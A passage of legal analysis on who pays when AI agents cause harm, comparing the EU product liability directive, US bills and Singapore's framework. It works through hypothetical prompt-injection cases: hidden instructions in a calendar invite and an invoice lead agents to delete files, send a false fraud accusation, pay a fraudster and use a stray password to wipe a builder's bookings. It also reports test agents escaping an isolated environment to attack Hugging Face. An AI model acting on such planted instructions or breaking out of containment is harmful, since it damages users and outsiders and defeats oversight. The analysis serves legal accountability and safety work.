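In *Russmedia*, a marketplace had duties towards the victim of an advertisement before anyone there knew about the advertisement. Product liability is similar in that it usually does not depend on what the maker knew about the particular item that triggered the harm. A claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused an injury. Not having to prove knowledge would help victims of prompt injection, because hardly any company will have known about the malicious text in advance.

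Courts developed product liability law for physical goods and have often been unsure whether it applies to software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly applies it to software. The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the original wording, "after 9 December", because it left products launched on that day under neither directive. An agent released earlier stays under the old rules, though a large enough update may count as a new product.

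### Software, services and components

The directive defines software as a product. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, this applies whether the software is stored on the user's computer or on a company's servers. The manufacturer is whoever develops the product or puts their own name or trademark on it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an agent under its own brand is therefore liable without fault for harm to people, even if another company built the agent.

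The directive does not cover services as such, but it treats a "related service" as a component. A related service is a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system. A language model that an app calls over the internet fits this definition well, because the app can do very little without the model.

A manufacturer is liable for a defective component only if the component is within its control, meaning that the manufacturer supplies it or consents to someone else supplying it. Making a connection technically possible or recommending a brand does not count as consent. But if a television maker presents a video app as part of the television, it is liable for defects in the app even when the buyer has to download it from another company's website.

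If a company supplies an assistant app with an MCP calendar tool, it is liable for defects in both. If the user instead finds the tool in a registry and connects it herself, the company is probably not liable for the tool's defects. It still has to design the app with such tools in mind, because a court must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people are likely to use with the app.

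The directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not apply to the content of an e-book or a media file. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI summary that falsely calls a builder a fraudster looks similar to that advice. An agent that deletes files is different, because the software itself does the damage when it runs.

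The directive also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Software with no price is still covered if users provide personal data in exchange for it, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. When a company builds volunteers' code into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteers, is liable for defects in that code. Someone who downloads a free agent directly from volunteers has nobody to sue under the directive.

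The exclusion is harder to apply to MCP's SDKs. They are free and belong to a project that Anthropic gave to the non-profit Linux Foundation, which suggests that they are excluded. But Anthropic maintains them and sells products that depend on them, so a claimant could argue that it supplies them in the course of its business.

### When an agent is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A notice that "the assistant may make mistakes" would be a poor defence, because warnings don't make an unsafe product safe.

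An agent is not defective just because someone can fool its model. Prompt injection may never be fully preventable, so the public is hardly entitled to expect an agent to be immune to it. But the public may well be entitled to expect that an agent will not wipe a hard drive when it reads a calendar. The court would look at the whole product, including the limits that the orchestrator places on the model.

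Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The defence would be little use in a claim over prompt injection, because the problem is already well known, and it doesn't matter that nobody has a complete fix. The test uses the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a company can't rely on not having read the research.

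A manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect arose after the product went on sale. For software it still controls, it loses this defence if the defect comes from an update or from the lack of a necessary security update. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that could have fixed a vulnerability and didn't may have to pay for the resulting damage. It keeps the defence if it offered the update and the owner failed to install it.

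Under Article 13 of the directive, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security vulnerability. In American negligence law, by contrast, Cline could at least try to argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. A claimant under the directive would still have to prove that the product was defective, and a successful attack doesn't prove that.

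### The calendar invitation

Suppose a woman in Germany subscribes in January 2027 to a new assistant app that manages her files, calendar and email. A German company sells it under its own brand. The app uses an American developer's model and comes with a calendar tool written by a two-person firm. A stranger sends her an invitation to a street party with an instruction hidden in the description. When she asks the app about her plans for that week, the model follows the instruction. The app deletes 4,000 family photographs from her laptop, then emails her neighbours that the builder who repaired her roof has a conviction for fraud.

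She has no back-up. A data recovery specialist charges her €900 and rescues 3,000 of the photographs. One of the neighbours cancels a €12,000 job with the builder.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The €900 for recovering photographs | Yes, as a cost of restoring private data |
| The sentimental value of the 1,000 lost photographs | Only if national law compensates it |
| The builder's lost job and reputation | No |
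| An illness that the accusation causes | Possibly, if it is medically recognised |

The destruction of data is a new category of damage. The woman would have had no material loss to claim if she had kept a free back-up or if the app's company had restored the files from a copy. A company could therefore avoid most such claims at little cost by having its app hold deleted files for 30 days before erasing them. The new law also drops the €500 excess that used to apply to property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

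She would probably get nothing for the photographs that nobody could recover. The directive leaves compensation for non-material losses to each country. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported in June 2026 that Germany's draft followed the country's general civil law. German law mostly reserves such compensation for injuries to the person, such as harm to body or health.

If she had also used the photographs to advertise a business, the directive wouldn't cover even the €900, because it excludes data used for professional purposes, including data the owner also uses privately. Physical property is excluded only if it is used exclusively for work, so a laptop used for both work and home qualifies. Companies can't claim under the directive at all, so a letting agency whose AI agent deleted its files would have to rely on its contracts or on ordinary negligence law.

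The directive also does not cover data that are stolen but not destroyed. If the hidden instruction had made the app send the photographs to a stranger without deleting the originals, the woman would have to use data-protection law. The same applies to the emails that postmark-mcp copied.

The builder is in a worse position than the woman. Under the directive, pure economic loss does not trigger liability, and damage to reputation is not among the listed kinds of damage. If the accusation gave him a medically recognised depression, he could claim for that and for the earnings he lost because of it. The app's company would reply that a false sentence is information, not a product. He could answer that the program was defective because it sent emails nobody had asked for, whatever they said. His argument seems stronger, but no court has ruled on it.

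He can still bring other claims, such as defamation, because the directive does not affect them. But the email came from the woman's account, so he may think of suing her first.

### Whom the woman could sue

| Party | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| The app's company | Manufacturer of the product, and liable for defective components within its control |
| Model developer | Maker of a component, and liable if the model itself was defective |
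| Calendar tool's firm | Maker of a component that apparently worked as it should |
| Volunteers whose free code the app uses | Outside the directive |
| Stranger who sent the invitation | Liable under ordinary law for deliberate harm |

The app's company is the obvious defendant. Its software deleted thousands of files because of text a stranger wrote, when it could have asked the woman first. She doesn't have to work out whether the fault lay in the model, the tool or the app's own code, because the company is responsible for all of them.

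She could also sue the model developer, but would have to show that a defect in the model made the app defective. Article 11 gives the developer a defence if it can prove that the app's design was to blame. The developer would point out that the model only generated a request to delete files, and that the app's company had connected it to the file system without any check. The calendar firm has the simpler answer that its tool delivered an invitation someone had really sent.

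If a court held both the app's company and the model developer liable, their liability would be joint and several, so the woman could recover the full €900 from either. Article 12 lets small software makers agree in advance that the company using their component will not pursue them for a share of the compensation. Inside Privacy found that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out, and that the German government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements. An agreement of this kind would not stop the woman from suing a small firm whose component was defective.

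The app's company could not use its terms of service to exclude liability to her either. But the directive would not interfere with such a term if the customer had lost only money. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan, for example, leaves customers to bear the losses from an AI agent.

A claim over an app from outside the EU would be more difficult. The directive lets victims sue an importer, an authorised representative or, if there is neither, a company that handles warehousing and delivery. These roles suit physical goods better than downloads, which may have no importer and are not kept in a warehouse. A distributor becomes liable if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same rule applies to an online marketplace only if consumers can buy from traders there and an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or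 someone under its control, was the seller. The rule would probably not cover a free registry such as npm.

### Proving what happened

The woman knows only that she asked about her week and her photographs disappeared. Under Article 9, once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in a form she can understand, which matters when the evidence is a log of several hundred tool calls.

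A court will presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the relevant evidence it has, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction. The recitals' example is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. An app that deletes a photo library when asked about the calendar seems nearly as clear a case. The company could argue that the app correctly carried out an instruction, but the instruction did not come from its user.

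Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite the disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumption for non-disclosure applies only to evidence the defendant has, so it doesn't clearly apply to a company that kept no logs. Under the recitals, a product is presumed defective if it can't keep logs that the law requires, which closes part of this gap. There may be no such law for an ordinary calendar assistant, in which case the woman would have to rely on the other presumptions.

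### Transposition in the member states

A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 had drafts, seven had taken only first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known progress.

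Germany has since joined the first group. The Bundestag's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* lists a vote for 8 October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that parliament passed the law that month and that it applies from 9 December. Austria is late. Its consultation on a draft closed on 12 November, and Januschewsky reports that no government bill had reached parliament by 4 December.

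In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. The courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as possible, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. If the woman had lived in Vienna, her €900 might have depended on how far an Austrian judge was willing to interpret the old law to fit the directive.

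The national laws will also differ in places. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for complicated cases, which the directive may not allow. Finland also omits the development risk defence. A victim faced with an unreadable log would do better in Denmark than in Finland. According to Inside Privacy, the Danish draft would let judges order a company to compile new documents from its existing information, while Finland's would let them decide only how existing evidence is presented.

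The European Commission also proposed a law to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps this left. In October, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the parties disagreed about reviving such rules. One Green MEP argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The directive already covers exploding chargers, so a new law would be more useful to people like the builder, whose losses the directive leaves out.

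### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), a U.S. Senate bill, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI products. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The AI LEAD Act defines harm to include financial and reputational injury, so the builder could claim for the lost job and the damage to his name, even if he had bought nothing from the developer. But the bill does not mention Section 230, and a company whose agent had copied the accusation from someone else's text would probably still try to use that defence.

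**Developers (section 101).** A claimant can sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The last ground is a form of strict liability. It covers foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and a court could easily find prompt injection foreseeable.

In a design claim, the claimant normally has to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The woman could suggest an approval box before any mass deletion. If she sued the model developer, she would need to suggest a better way of building the model, which is much harder to describe and would require expert witnesses. She wouldn't need an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill imposes the requirement on careless design claims but doesn't repeat it for strict liability,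 so claimants might avoid it by suing under strict liability instead.

Under section 102 of the AI LEAD Act, a deployer is liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modifies the product, or if it intentionally misuses the product and so causes the harm. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate and that alters the product's purpose, function, design or use. Connecting a calendar to a model sold for building agents would not qualify, because the developer expects customers to do that.

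**When the deployer is liable in the developer's place (section 302).** If the developer is bankrupt, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the court may hold the deployer liable to the same extent as the developer. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer, though it may get little back if the developer is bankrupt. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss from the case a deployer that has not modified or misused the product.

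The rule makes sense for a business that chooses a cheap agent from a company nobody can find. But the bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system, including for personal purposes. If the app's developer disappeared, the builder could apparently ask a court to make the woman pay for a defect in the software that deleted her photographs. The word "may" would let a judge refuse, but limiting the rule to businesses would be safer.

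Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act would bar developers from using contracts with deployers to waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. The same ban would apply to the terms and conditions that users accept. The EU directive forbids even reasonable limits on liability to the injured person.

The bill's treatment of shared fault is confusing. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", but joint and several liability is not normally limited to a party's own portion. *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the summary by the bill's sponsors, Durbin and Hawley, mentions joint and several liability but omits the limit. A court would have to decide whether to apply the limit. If the builder lost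 $12,000 and a bankrupt company had caused three-quarters of the harm, that decision would determine whether he could recover the full amount or only $3,000.

The bill also has no exclusion for open-source software, and its definition of an AI system includes almost any program that helps to make decisions or take actions. The two people who wrote the calendar tool could therefore count as developers of an AI system, and so could a volunteer who wrote one. The heading of section 101 refers to liability for harm to a "business or consumer", but section 301 lists only individuals and government lawyers among those who may sue. An incorporated letting agency might therefore suffer harm but have no right to sue.

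### A model bill for the states

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has written a bill for state legislatures to adopt, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The bill focuses on the most capable models and would classify each one as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. Any harmful output would count as "the product of the model", whether or not anyone foresaw it. The bill does not include the European rule that information is not a product.

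A developer could avoid being treated as the manufacturer by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning, prompts and retrieval of outside documents would not count as alterations, so the American developer in the example could not claim that the app's company had substantially altered its model.

Under section 6, developers, distributors and deployers would be jointly and severally liable for harm from a defective model if their own conduct was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause. To divide the cost among them, a court would consider how much each contributed to the defect, what information each had and how close each was to the harm. A contract could not make another company in the chain cover the developer's liability. The Institute argues that developers often use such clauses to shift risk to customers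 who can do little to test the model. A developer could still promise to cover its customers' losses.

The bill covers agents in more detail than the other two texts. In deciding whether a model is defective, a court would consider whether its safeguards were reasonably robust against prompt injection, and whether a person could approve individual actions or stop the system in time. A control that is impractical to use would not prevent a court from finding the model defective. An approval box that hides half the message, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, would be an example.

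Developers would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years. If they could not produce them, the court could assume that the missing records were unfavourable. This rule directly addresses the problem of a company that keeps no logs, which the EU directive addresses only partly. However, the duty falls on the model's developer, and the app's company may have the best record of what happened to the photographs.

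| | EU directive | AI LEAD Act | Model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost money or reputation | Not covered alone | Covered | Depends on the state's product law |
| Non-commercial open-source software | Excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Several companies at fault | Each can owe the whole | Unclear | Each can owe the whole |
| No records | Presumption only where the law required logs | No special rule | Court may assume the worst |

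The bill's "value chain" consists of those who build, distribute, integrate or deploy the model. A tool provider that only returns text to the model isn't clearly part of that chain. Even the developer of postmark-mcp might fall outside it, though other laws would certainly apply to him. The bill also doesn't cover an agent that runs on a small model that isn't capable enough to count as "frontier".

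### Is a sound component defective when someone misuses it?

American courts have long dealt with companies whose parts end up in other companies' dangerous products. Under the component-parts doctrine, as the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* states it, the seller of a component is liable if the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. The seller is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration makes that product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

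DuPont benefited from this doctrine in the 1990s. It had sold Teflon to Vitek, which used it in jaw implants that broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so the patients sued DuPont. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont because Teflon was safe for many purposes and DuPont had not designed the implants. Without this doctrine, a supplier of a general-purpose material would have to become an expert in every product its customers might make.

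A model developer could make the same argument. Its model can be used for anything from summarising poems to running a factory, and the developer can't study every app that uses it. If a company's app connects the model to a customer's files with no approval prompt or back-up, the developer could say that the danger comes mainly from the app and that the model, like Teflon, is not itself defective.

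The comparison with Teflon is weaker in one respect, because the model itself turned the street party invitation into a request to delete files, while Teflon played no active part in becoming an implant. Following a stranger's hidden instruction is a fault in the model, even if every model sometimes does it. A sensible test of whether this fault amounts to a defect would be to compare the model with the alternatives available at the time. If similar models obeyed an ordinary injection once in 1,000 attempts and this one did so once in ten, it would be fair to call it defective. If it was among the best, the claimant should have to base the claim on the app's design instead. The models would need to be tested in conditions that resemble the app's real use, since a model may resist attacks in one setting and fail in another.

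The second situation may matter more in practice. Selling a part, or making it to the buyer's specification, does not usually count as substantial participation, but helping to design the finished product can. Anthropic supplied the model, the orchestrator and a risky sample configuration for agents on GitHub, which is considerably more than DuPont did for Vitek. A developer that only sells access to its model and publishes a manual is much closer to DuPont's position. The doctrine is irrelevant to a company such as OpenAI that sells its own complete agent, because the agent is the finished product.

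Component makers may also have to warn users of danger. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered ship equipment that manufacturers had delivered without the asbestos parts it needed to work. The Court held that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires a part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. The ruling covers only maritime cases. If courts extended its reasoning to agents, a model developer could argue that every competent app maker has heard of prompt injection, but not that a user who wanted help with her calendar has.

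Tools usually have a stronger defence than models. A calendar tool that delivers an invitation accurately, or a search tool that returns a page as its author wrote it, is working as intended. That defence might be weaker for a tool sold specifically for use with agents. Its maker knows that a model will read everything the tool returns, and could label text from outsiders or leave out invitation descriptions from unknown senders. If most competing tools did this, users might be entitled to expect it. A tool whose code sends data to a hidden recipient is clearly defective.

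European law reaches much the same result in a different way. A component's manufacturer is liable only if the component is defective, and can avoid liability by showing that the finished product's design was to blame. But in Europe the manufacturer has to prove that defence, while an American claimant generally has to prove that the component was defective or that its seller took part in designing the finished product. This difference could decide a case when nobody outside the two companies knows which of them made which decisions.

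### What suppliers must tell each other

The EU's AI Act regulates safety, not compensation, but it could produce some of the missing evidence. Article 25(4) applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that employers use to select job applicants. The company that provides the system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies it with AI systems, tools, services, components or processes. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

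For a system that scores CVs, this should include how the model behaves when a candidate hides an instruction in the document. The rule would not cover the calendar app, which is unlikely to be high-risk. It also exempts suppliers who offer free and open-source tools to the public, which would include many MCP tools. General-purpose models have to comply even if they are open-source.

Article 25(4) gives an injured person no right to compensation, but if the company disclosed the agreement in a product liability case, the agreement could determine which supplier pays. A model developer could more easily blame the finished product's design if it had reported its injection test results and recommended human approval. This would be much harder for a developer that had promised a model resistant to hidden instructions and withheld bad test results.

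## Proposals for a duty of care on those who build and run agents

A claimant who relies on a duty of care must prove that a company was careless, not that its product was defective. American judges can already recognise such duties case by case, but in 2026 members of Congress proposed writing them into federal law. Several of their proposals are mainly about agents that break into computers on their own, so they are less suited to cases where the harm begins with a stranger's email.

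Lawmakers had in mind an incident in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites an investigation which found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack.

### One email and two victims

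Suppose the letting agency and the builder are in California. The agency pays for an app whose agent handles its email and bills. One company sells the app and wrote the orchestrator, another developed the model, and an independent programmer wrote the email tool.

A stranger emails the agency an invoice with a hidden instruction. The tool delivers the email accurately, and the model follows the instruction. The agent pays the stranger $8,000 of the agency's money. The agent then finds a password that the builder once sent the agency by mistake, logs in to his booking system and deletes his appointments. He spends $2,000 restoring the system and loses $4,000 of work while it is down.

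The stranger is liable for everything, but nobody can find him. The agency wants to recover its $8,000 from one of the companies behind the agent. The builder wants $6,000 from anyone who can pay, but he has no contract with those companies.

### What each proposal covers

| Proposal | Who owes the duty | Standard | Harm covered | Who may sue | If a third party's tool started the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
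| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Recklessness for operators, reasonable safeguards for developers | Hacking | Victims, and federal and state attorneys general | The developer still needs safeguards. The tool provider has no separate duty |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Liability despite reasonable care | Harm that an agent causes | Those harmed, including outsiders | The developer probably pays |
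| Blackburn draft | Developers and deployers | Reasonable care | Foreseeable harm | Injured people and attorneys general | Either may be liable if the danger was foreseeable. The tool provider loses Section 230 |
| AI AGENT Act | Companies whose agents act for users | Loyalty and security | Mainly harm to the agent's own user | Mostly a matter for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The agent's vendor may have fallen short. The tool provider has no clear duty |
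| California's AB 316 | Nobody new | Existing law, minus one defence | Whatever existing law covers | Anyone with an existing claim | The defendant may still blame the tool |
| Singapore's framework | Mainly the deployer | Voluntary good practice | Risks from agents generally | Nobody, under the framework itself | Depends on the contracts between the companies |

AB 316 is the only one of the six that is binding law. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act as S. 5051 on 21 July. The Hawley–Murphy bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is at an earlier stage than some reports imply. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced it, but Hawley's press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that they "announced" it. The CLAIM Act and the Blackburn draft are discussion drafts,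 which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. A discussion draft does not lapse, because it has not been formally introduced, but it would still need a sponsor.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, targets people who knowingly or intentionally get into a computer without permission. In the builder's case, only the stranger meant to do that. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the need to prove intent could limit such laws, because Congress wrote them with human offenders in mind (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

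Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed amending the Act. The fullest description of their tests for liability is in a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator (a deployer) would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both would face criminal penalties as well as civil claims.

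The operator's test, as reported, is odd because recklessness normally describes a person who ignores a known risk, and software has no such state of mind. Hawley had earlier described the test more simply as liability for users who deploy an agent recklessly. Under either version, the letting agency is not liable, because it used an ordinary office product in the ordinary way. Cline might have been liable if its managers had read Khan's January warning and knowingly left the agent running.

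Hawley also spoke at first of "reckless design" by AI firms, but the later accounts describe a test of reasonable safeguards, which is much easier for a victim to meet. Any good coding agent can find and exploit some security flaws, so nearly every developer should know that its agent can hack. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. The builder has a strong argument here that the app could have stopped the agent from using any password that the agency had not given it for the task.

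He would still have to establish whether the "developer" is the company that trained the model, the company that built the app around it, or both. If it is only the company that trained the model, the builder would have to show that better training was a reasonable safeguard, even though the cheaper safeguard was in the app.

The existing Act could also hinder the builder's claim. Victims of hacking can already sue if their losses reach $5,000 within a year, as the builder's do, but the Act forbids civil suits over the negligent design of software. Unless the amendment overrides that ban, developers would cite it in every case.

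Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, according to 葉. Prison is hard to justify when an executive didn't know about something but should have. Congress could keep the "should have known" test for compensation and require at least recklessness for a crime.

The agency gets little help from this bill. The agent paid the stranger through a bank connection the agency itself had set up, which does not look much like hacking. To recover the $8,000, the agency would have to rely on its contract with the app's company or on an ordinary negligence claim.

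### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

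This would spare the builder the most expensive part of a lawsuit, which is identifying a missing safeguard and paying an expert to explain how a better model would have behaved.

It would also fill a gap that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has described. He told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". If every company in the builder's case had been careful and the attack had still got through, none of them would have been negligent, and the builder could recover only from the stranger. But if a bookkeeper at the agency had fallen for the same email and wiped the builder's appointments, the agency might well have had to pay as the bookkeeper's employer.

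The scope of the duty depends on which harms count. If a developer had to pay for every loss its agent caused, it would owe the builder money for a job he lost because the agent correctly reported that his licence had expired. The word "misconduct" in the title suggests something narrower, such as conduct that would be wrongful in a person, which would include deleting a stranger's appointments but not reporting a true fact.

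A rule that covers only developers has a further problem if the model's developer pays. That company would be paying for harm caused by the lack of an approval box that only the app's company could have added. It could use its contracts to charge careless customers more or refuse to serve them. This might work quite well when the developer runs the model on its own servers. It would not work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer has no contract with the model's users and can't see what they have connected it to.

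### The Blackburn draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act of 18 March 2026 would place a duty of care on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The law firm sees the draft as a move towards product liability. The draft shares much of its approach with the AI LEAD Act.

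The builder could easily show that this kind of harm was foreseeable. He could sue the app's company for letting the agent use a password it had come across. He could also sue the agency for giving an agent access to years of old emails, though a court might not expect a small business to have considered that risk.

The draft would also end Section 230, PYMNTS reports. This would make little difference to a claim over the deleted appointments, since a claim about an action may fall outside Section 230 anyway. It would matter more if the hidden instruction had made the agent tell the builder's customers by email that he was a convicted fraudster, because the app's company could no longer argue that the accusation was somebody else's content.

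Repealing Section 230 would remove an immunity, but it would not by itself make anyone liable. Courts would go back to the older rules about publishers and distributors, and a registry that scanned its tools could be treated as a publisher for doing so, as Prodigy was for screening its users' posts. If Congress repeals Section 230, the repeal should also state that checking content does not make a company the publisher of that content.

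The White House has taken nearly the opposite position on developers. According to The Fulcrum's summary, its framework says that developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. The stranger's invoice is a very clear case of third-party misuse, so if the framework is read literally, the builder would lose against the developer however poor the developer's safeguards were. That would be a large departure from ordinary negligence law, under which the decorator who left a door unlocked had to pay for the theft.

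*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September. That draft combines a duty of care for AI firms with a power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws. Blackburn's draft would also override some state rules, but it expressly lets states give people greater protection.

### The AI AGENT Act

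Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act began as a competition measure. *AI AGENT Act* (2026), his office's summary of the June draft, is largely about giving customers a real choice of agents. An agent can't compete for a user's business if large platforms refuse to let it into the user's accounts. But once it has access to those accounts with the user's credentials, the user needs some assurance about how it will behave.

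CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) reports that Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents and wants agents to operate like fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a solicitor holding a client's money, must put another person's interests first. Under the bill, the FTC would also create independent bodies to vet the companies that sell agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

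An agent that chose a more expensive insurer because the insurer paid the agent's vendor a commission would clearly breach a duty of loyalty. The $8,000 payment is less clearly disloyal. A solicitor who sends a client's money to a fraudster after receiving a convincing email may have been careless, but he has not been disloyal. The agency would do better to argue that the app's security, which the vetting bodies should have examined before the app reached the market, was inadequate.

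The builder would get almost nothing from the bill, because fiduciary duties are owed to the client and he is not the app's client. If the bill opens more accounts to agents, people like him would face somewhat more risk, because an injected instruction can do damage in any account an agent can enter.

A separate House bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would help with the more basic problem of identifying agents on a network and finding out who is behind them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for this, which Axios notes would be voluntary for most organisations. With such standards, the builder's booking system might at least record that an agent had logged in and whose it was.

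### California and Singapore

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. They may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot and lost, even though no statute barred the argument.

AB 316 leaves every other defence in place. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can present evidence that someone else was at fault. In the builder's case, the app's company could not argue that the model decided to do it. But it would have little need to, because it could argue that a criminal planted the instruction, that the model's developer trained the model badly, or that the agency should never have kept the password. The law therefore makes little difference to most injection cases, and has more effect when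 an agent does something harmful and there is no outsider to blame.

Other states are considering broader laws. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes some bills that would make developers and deployers jointly liable, and others that would offer a safe harbour to companies that follow a recognised method of managing risk. A safe harbour would be easier to defend if the recognised method included specific limits on what an agent can do, because a company can follow a general method and still leave out the approval box.

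Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI creates no right to sue, but it is more practical than the American texts. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before using it, to choose which actions need a person's approval, to test and monitor the agent, and to train the people who use it. An agency that followed this advice would have required approval for any payment to a new account, which would probably have saved the $8,000. It would also have given the agent access only to recent emails, which might have kept the builder's password out of reach.

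Guidance like this can still affect a lawsuit, because a court deciding what a reasonable company would have done can consider published advice. An agency that had ignored all of it would find it hard to defend itself. But the framework holds the deployer accountable, which here is the letting agency, and the agency knows less about agents than anyone else in the chain.

### Borrowing duties from human agents

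Some legal scholars would start from the rules for people who act on others' behalf. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that, because AI programs have no intentions to examine, the law should hold them to objective standards of conduct and make the people and companies who use them responsible. One way to apply this standard is to compare an AI agent's conduct with that of a reasonable human agent in the same job.

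In the example of the stranger's invoice, a reasonable bookkeeper who found an instruction to pay a new account would check with the manager, particularly if the instruction was in white text at the bottom of the page. A reasonable bookkeeper who came across the builder's password would not use it, even if an invoice contained an instruction to do so. The agent's conduct falls short of this standard in both respects. The builder could prove that with the email and the record of what the agent did, without having to show how the model worked or what its developer should have done in training.

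But people also fall for fraudulent emails. The FBI received reports of about $2.8 billion in losses from business email fraud in the United States in 2024. A more convincing invoice might have fooled a reasonable bookkeeper, and the comparison would then excuse the agent even if its software could have checked the account number against every previous payment in a second. A human standard is useful as a minimum, but it should not excuse a company for leaving out an easy check just because no human could have done it.

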